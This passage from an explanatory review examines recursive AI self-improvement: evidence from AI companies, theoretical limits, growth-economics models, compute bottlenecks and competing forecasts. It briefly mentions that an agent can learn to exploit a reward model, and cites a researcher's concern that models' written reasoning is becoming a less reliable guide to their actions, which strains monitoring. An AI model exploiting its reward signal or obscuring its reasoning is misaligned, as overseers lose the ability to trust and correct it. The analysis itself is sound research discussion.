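None of the published figures isolates the contribution of self-critique. Anthropic's figure for the share of code written by Claude combines first drafts with revisions. Anthropic's study of the automated reviewer estimated how many past bugs the reviewer would have caught, but not whether catching them would have led to better models sooner. OpenAI's monitoring data measure how much text agents produced but not what they improved. METR's estimate includes every way AI might help, from writing code to running experiments.

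A company could measure self-critique's contribution more directly by randomly assigning similar research tasks to agents with and without a self-critique step. The agents without it would use the same amount of computing power to make new attempts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a comparison.

### What people still decide

At OpenAI, people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic describes a similar division of labour, in which its staff decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. They also review code, which has become a bottleneck because Claude writes it faster than they can read it. Anthropic's employees now have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them.

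Anthropic argues that this doesn't prevent compounding progress, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that. If people spend nearly all their time on direction, each can steer much more work. This argument seems right but incomplete, because it makes the quality of the direction more important. An agent with a poor goal can now waste far more computing power before anyone notices, and a model's judgement of research directions is much harder to check than its code.

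People may choose to keep some of their role in AI research even if models become good at it. Pachocki sees keeping people involved in improving AI as the main challenge in automating the research. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

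## Theoretical and economic arguments about limits

A year of data from one company can't show whether AI's gains will keep compounding, so some researchers have turned to theory. Some ask what a system could achieve without outside information. Others treat AI research as an industry and ask whether it can grow faster than new ideas become harder to find.

### A closed system and its feedback

In its purest form, self-improvement would mean that a system learned only from its own output. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, imagines an agent in a system that receives nothing from the outside world. An observer judges whether the agent is improving but can't tell the agent. Schaul compares this to a circle of philosophers who talk undisturbed for thousands of years.

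Schaul argues that such an agent could master any ability if it met three conditions. Its feedback has to be informative and match what the observer wants, its experience has to cover everything the observer cares about, and it needs enough memory and computing power.

The condition on feedback is the hardest to meet. Inside a closed system, feedback can come only from a stand-in for the observer, such as a reward function or a model acting as critic. Reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour if the feedback is sound, but it has no way to fix faulty feedback. Schaul thinks no current training signal for language models is good enough. Predicting the next token grounds a model in real text but can't take it beyond that text. Human judgements reflect what people want, but they have to come from outside the system. A reward model trained on those judgements lets the system run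 without further outside input, but the agent can learn to exploit the reward model.

Schaul proposes that the agent play many "language games", each with narrow rules and its own score. A critic then only has to judge which games are worth playing, and it can do so after seeing the results. But if the agent also invents and chooses the games, the feedback problem recurs, because that choice has no clear score.

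A closed system can still contain a proof checker. In Schaul's example, an agent writes mathematical proofs and earns a reward whenever the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of a new theorem from a list. The agent also collects its own lemmas until it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Executing code can also provide reliable feedback. Even with such feedback, an agent that searches too narrowly may never write a proof that the checker would accept. Schaul's argument does not cover physical experiments, because they bring new information into the system, which is then no longer closed.

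### How much outside signal a loop needs

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Hector Zenil and co-workers consider a model trained only to imitate its predecessor's output. If the training works perfectly, the new model reproduces its predecessor exactly. Otherwise the new model differs, but nothing makes the difference an improvement. It also tends to lose diversity. In the simplest case, training on *N* samples removes on average 1/*N* of the remaining diversity, so a loop that uses 1,000 samples a round loses half its diversity in about 693 rounds.

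Outside data can prevent this, even if each round uses less of it than the last. Suppose each new model combines its predecessor's output with a share of accurate outside data, which removes the same share of the remaining error. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 of its original size, and approaches zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size, because the shares add up to only about 0.64 instead of growing without limit as they do in the first case. Zenil and co-workers use this result to correct the stronger claim that the outside share must stay above some minimum.

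The weakest premise is that each model learns to imitate everything its predecessor wrote. Most working systems select what to train on, so the outcome depends on how well they select. Zenil and colleagues count proof checkers, program tests, measurements and experiments as outside signals, even when no person takes part and a model writes every training example. Their result therefore doesn't limit AlphaEvolve or a chess program that learns by playing itself. It is more relevant to systems that also rewrite their own standards, because they have fewer ways to detect their errors.

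### What computability theory rules out

Computability theory studies which problems a program could solve given unlimited time and memory. For example, no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that a system can't move beyond its class of solvable problems by rewriting itself. The proof treats the whole system, including the part that does the rewriting, as data for one fixed program that carries out each step, so that program can compute anything the system eventually computes.

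The theorem's premises are mild, and Lu applies it to AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also covers systems that run code or use a proof checker, because those tools are themselves programs. Lu counts data from people or experiments as an added resource, but a finite amount of data can't raise the class, because a program could include it.

This is a weak argument for a limit on practical progress, and Lu explicitly rejects that interpretation. A home computer from 1980 with unlimited memory and time could solve every problem that a modern data centre can. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores more and more answers in a table, which lets it answer a growing range of questions quickly without ever leaving its class.

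*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses related mathematics to study how a system decides which changes to keep. It proves that no program can accept every real improvement and reject every other change. The proof relies on proposed changes that work badly if the program accepts them and well if it rejects them, so either decision is wrong.

This result still applies to a gatekeeper that uses a proof checker and requires a proof of each improvement. Such a gatekeeper won't accept a false improvement, but it will miss real ones it can't prove. The theorem's strongest assumption is that the gatekeeper must handle unlimited proposals and behaviour. If there are finitely many proposals and each gets a fixed amount of testing, a program can test them all and reliably find the ones that raise the score. Practical systems work roughly this way, and their remaining difficulty is that the score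 may leave out something important.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that self-improvement may falter unless a system can simulate its own workings. They build on John von Neumann's reasoning in the 1940s that machines below a critical size can only build machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can build machines that are equally or more complex. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine had to contain a description of itself. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can obtain their own code, and Zhang and colleagues use it to construct a program that simulates itself and tests changes before making them.

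If complete self-improvement means the ability to change any part of oneself deliberately, it seems to require a self-description. The premise that sustained improvement requires this ability is less convincing. People have made language models far more capable without knowing what most of the weights do, and an AI that took over their work could presumably do the same. Skill∞ also improved its own procedure for improving skills by editing text, without access to its model's weights.

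Zhang and colleagues present introspection only as a possible requirement. They say their view that current models fall short of it is based on the models' architecture, not on Kleene's theorem. They cite early experiments on self-critique as evidence that self-improvement stalls, but newer models do much better on problems they can check.

Running code, checking proofs or doing experiments would not meet the proposed requirement, because these give a system information about its results but not necessarily about itself. An agent that can read its harness, training code and weights comes closer, though it may not understand what it reads.

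### A growth model for AI research

None of these arguments predicts how fast a system could improve. For that, economists use models of research in which new ideas become harder to find. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability, and let *R* be research effort. In a model based on the work of the economist Charles Jones,

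growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*ᵐ/*A*ᵈ

The exponent *m* measures how much research speeds up when effort increases. It is below 1 if researchers often duplicate one another's work. The exponent *d* measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If a fixed number of people do the research, *R* stays the same while *A* rises, so growth slows whenever *d* is above zero.

When AI does the research, better software also increases the research effort. Suppose *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(*d* − *m*) times as long as the last, so growth speeds up if *m* is greater than *d* and slows down if *m* is less than *d*. The table assumes that *m* is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

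| *d* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.81 times | 4.7 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 1.23 times | 30 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good. With *d* at 0.7, even infinitely many doublings would take about 5.3 years in total, so the model predicts infinite quality by then. Real software would reach a physical limit first. With *d* at 1.3, growth slows but never stops, whereas accuracy in a self-critique loop with constant fix and break rates approaches a ceiling.

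The ratio *m*/*d* can be estimated from past growth rates. If software quality and research effort both grow steadily, it equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both have tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down. But the estimates of software progress they review vary widely. One, which covers only the first stage of training, is that quality grew 2.5-fold a year, which would lower the ratio to 0.83. Another is that it grew tenfold, which would raise the ratio to 2.1.

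### When computing power runs short

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows much faster than the supply of chips, they may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

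How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for computing power. Suppose research effort depends on labour, *L*, and computing power, *K*, through a formula that economists often use:

*R* = (½*L*ˢ + ½*K*ˢ) to the power 1/*s*

Both inputs start at 1, and then labour rises a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. If *s* is 0.5, the two are good substitutes and *R* rises about 30 times. If *s* is −1, they are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. *R* then doesn't quite double, and even unlimited labour could only double it. In that case, better software would soon stop adding to research effort, and growth would slow even if *m* were much larger than *d*.

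In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out whether labour and computing power are closer to substitutes or complements. They used data from four AI laboratories to examine how the mix of the two responded to changes in their relative prices. The two were substitutes in one specification of their model and complements in the other.

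*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu also helped write, describes these findings as inconclusive. One unresolved question is whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. A company could learn more by randomly giving its teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

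A shortage of chips could also limit progress after the research is done. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in training methods have helped large training runs more than small ones. If that continues, AI researchers might invent methods that their company lacks the computing power to use. But the pattern may also reflect developers' priorities, since they expected more chips every year and had little reason to search for methods that work best with a fixed supply.

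More capable AI can also bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips. This feedback loop is slower than one that involves only software, because companies have to build factories and power stations. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, but it can't continue at that rate indefinitely, because spending on chips would eventually take up too much of the economy.

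### The 15% threshold

The simple model assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software quality. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a chain of three links: the effect of research effort on software quality, of software quality on AI's abilities, and of those abilities on research effort. If the product of the three effects is greater than 1, progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

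They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate the effect of research on software at 1, the ratio *m*/*d* from before, and the effect of software on ability at about 6.5. The effect of ability on research must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

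For comparison, they roughly estimated the actual effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff became 4 times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. A 15% gain per point would have made them more than 9 times as productive. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's March survey and is probably too high. It also measures only people's productivity, which is one input to research, so the true effect may well be below 9% per point.

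However, 9% is an average, and the effect has probably grown. If productivity had risen to only 1.1 times its starting level over the first 8 points, and then to 4 times the starting level over the next 8, each of the later points would have added about 17.5%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet self-sustaining but might become so soon.

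### Acceleration that fades

AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) explains the difference with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Suppose one improvement could make later research 20% more productive, but only half of this benefit survives testing and reaches the next system. The same improvement makes further progress 8% harder. The reproduction number is then 10% divided by 8%, or 1.25, so the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. If the number were below 1, the effects would fade. It plays much the same role as the ratio *r*.

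In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed therefore doesn't show that the reproduction number is above 1. The number could also pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration. In this example, an improvement's effect can grow by a factor of at most 1.25 per development cycle, however fast the research becomes, because the benefit feeds back into research only when the next system is ready.

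A period of self-amplification may also end. As researchers use up the ideas within one approach, progress gets harder and the number can fall below 1 until they find a new one. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt" that ends when the parts of training that AI can't improve make up most of the cost.

Burtsev also shows that several companies can have a reproduction number above 1 together when none does alone. For example, if two companies would each have a number of 0.7 alone, and improvements at one benefit the other with a strength of 0.4, their combined number is 1.1. Estimates from a single company could therefore miss a feedback loop that runs through published research, shared software or staff who change employers. Burtsev's scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and the quantities in the model are hard to measure.

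### Rapid acceleration or lossy self-improvement

Some people expect AI progress to accelerate rapidly because companies will be able to run so many AI systems as researchers. In early 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading company's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Schmidhuber told Der Spiegel that the only limits are the speed of light and available computing power. Economists who worry about bottlenecks might accept much of this, but computing power is one of their main concerns.

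Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes the opposing case in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He says recursive self-improvement assumes that models can keep improving themselves, that each gain leads to a larger one, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. He agrees that models are already making research much faster, but he expects friction to undermine all three assumptions, so progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

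Lambert's first objection is that agents do well at improving a single measure, such as a model's prediction error, while the best researchers have to balance many. He attributes over 90% of the difficulty of post-training to gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging other abilities. One reply is that agents are beginning to manage conflicting measures. In A-Evolve-Training, agents recognised that their internal test had become misleading, though they needed an outside leaderboard to do so. A reader of Lambert's essay replied that models can create almost unlimited useful training data in mathematics, and might later do the same in coding and physics.

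Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents, because similar models tend to have similar ideas and a few skilled people still have to direct them. He cites Amdahl's law, which limits how much dividing up work can speed up a project. If 90% of the project can be split among any number of workers but the other 10% has to be done in sequence, it can go at most 10 times as fast, which would still be an enormous speed-up for AI research.

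OpenAI directed 10,000 agents at one problem in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which Lambert had thought would be nearly impossible. That project had a clear goal, and staff helped pass ideas between groups of agents. Choosing a direction for AI research may be much harder to divide among agents. Chen and colleagues point out that someone has to decide which questions deserve attention before anyone can check a result, and a better checker doesn't help with that decision.

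Companies also have limited money and chips, and people will continue to decide who gets them, though Lambert considers this a smaller source of friction. Cunningham and colleagues add that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A counterargument is that better software reduces the computing power needed for a given result, and that commercial success pays for more computing power.

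Lambert supports the general claim that progress gets harder by quoting an argument that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake", which includes the observation that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is some evidence that ideas get harder to find, which the growth model already allows for through *d*. But a fall in patents per person doesn't show what would happen if the number of researchers grew a hundredfold.

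Other sceptics think that particular resources will run out. Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data, such as better selection of training text. If so, clever AI researchers might still lack the data they need. Cunningham and colleagues reply that AI could help to produce some of this data, including new tasks for reinforcement learning. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, where agents quickly take the ones that are easiest to reach. Burtsev's model suggests that a new approach can make easy improvements available again, but the process would sustain itself only if agents helped to find that approach.

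Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR (2026) observes that Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while others use it for any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement. METR finds none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Forecasters also predict different things. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In February 2026, METR published a simple model by Kwa that predicted AI would automate 99% of AI research and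 development around 2032. Clark and Kwa were forecasting automation, which doesn't guarantee acceleration. If *d* is greater than *m*, each doubling would take longer than the last even if AI did all of the research.
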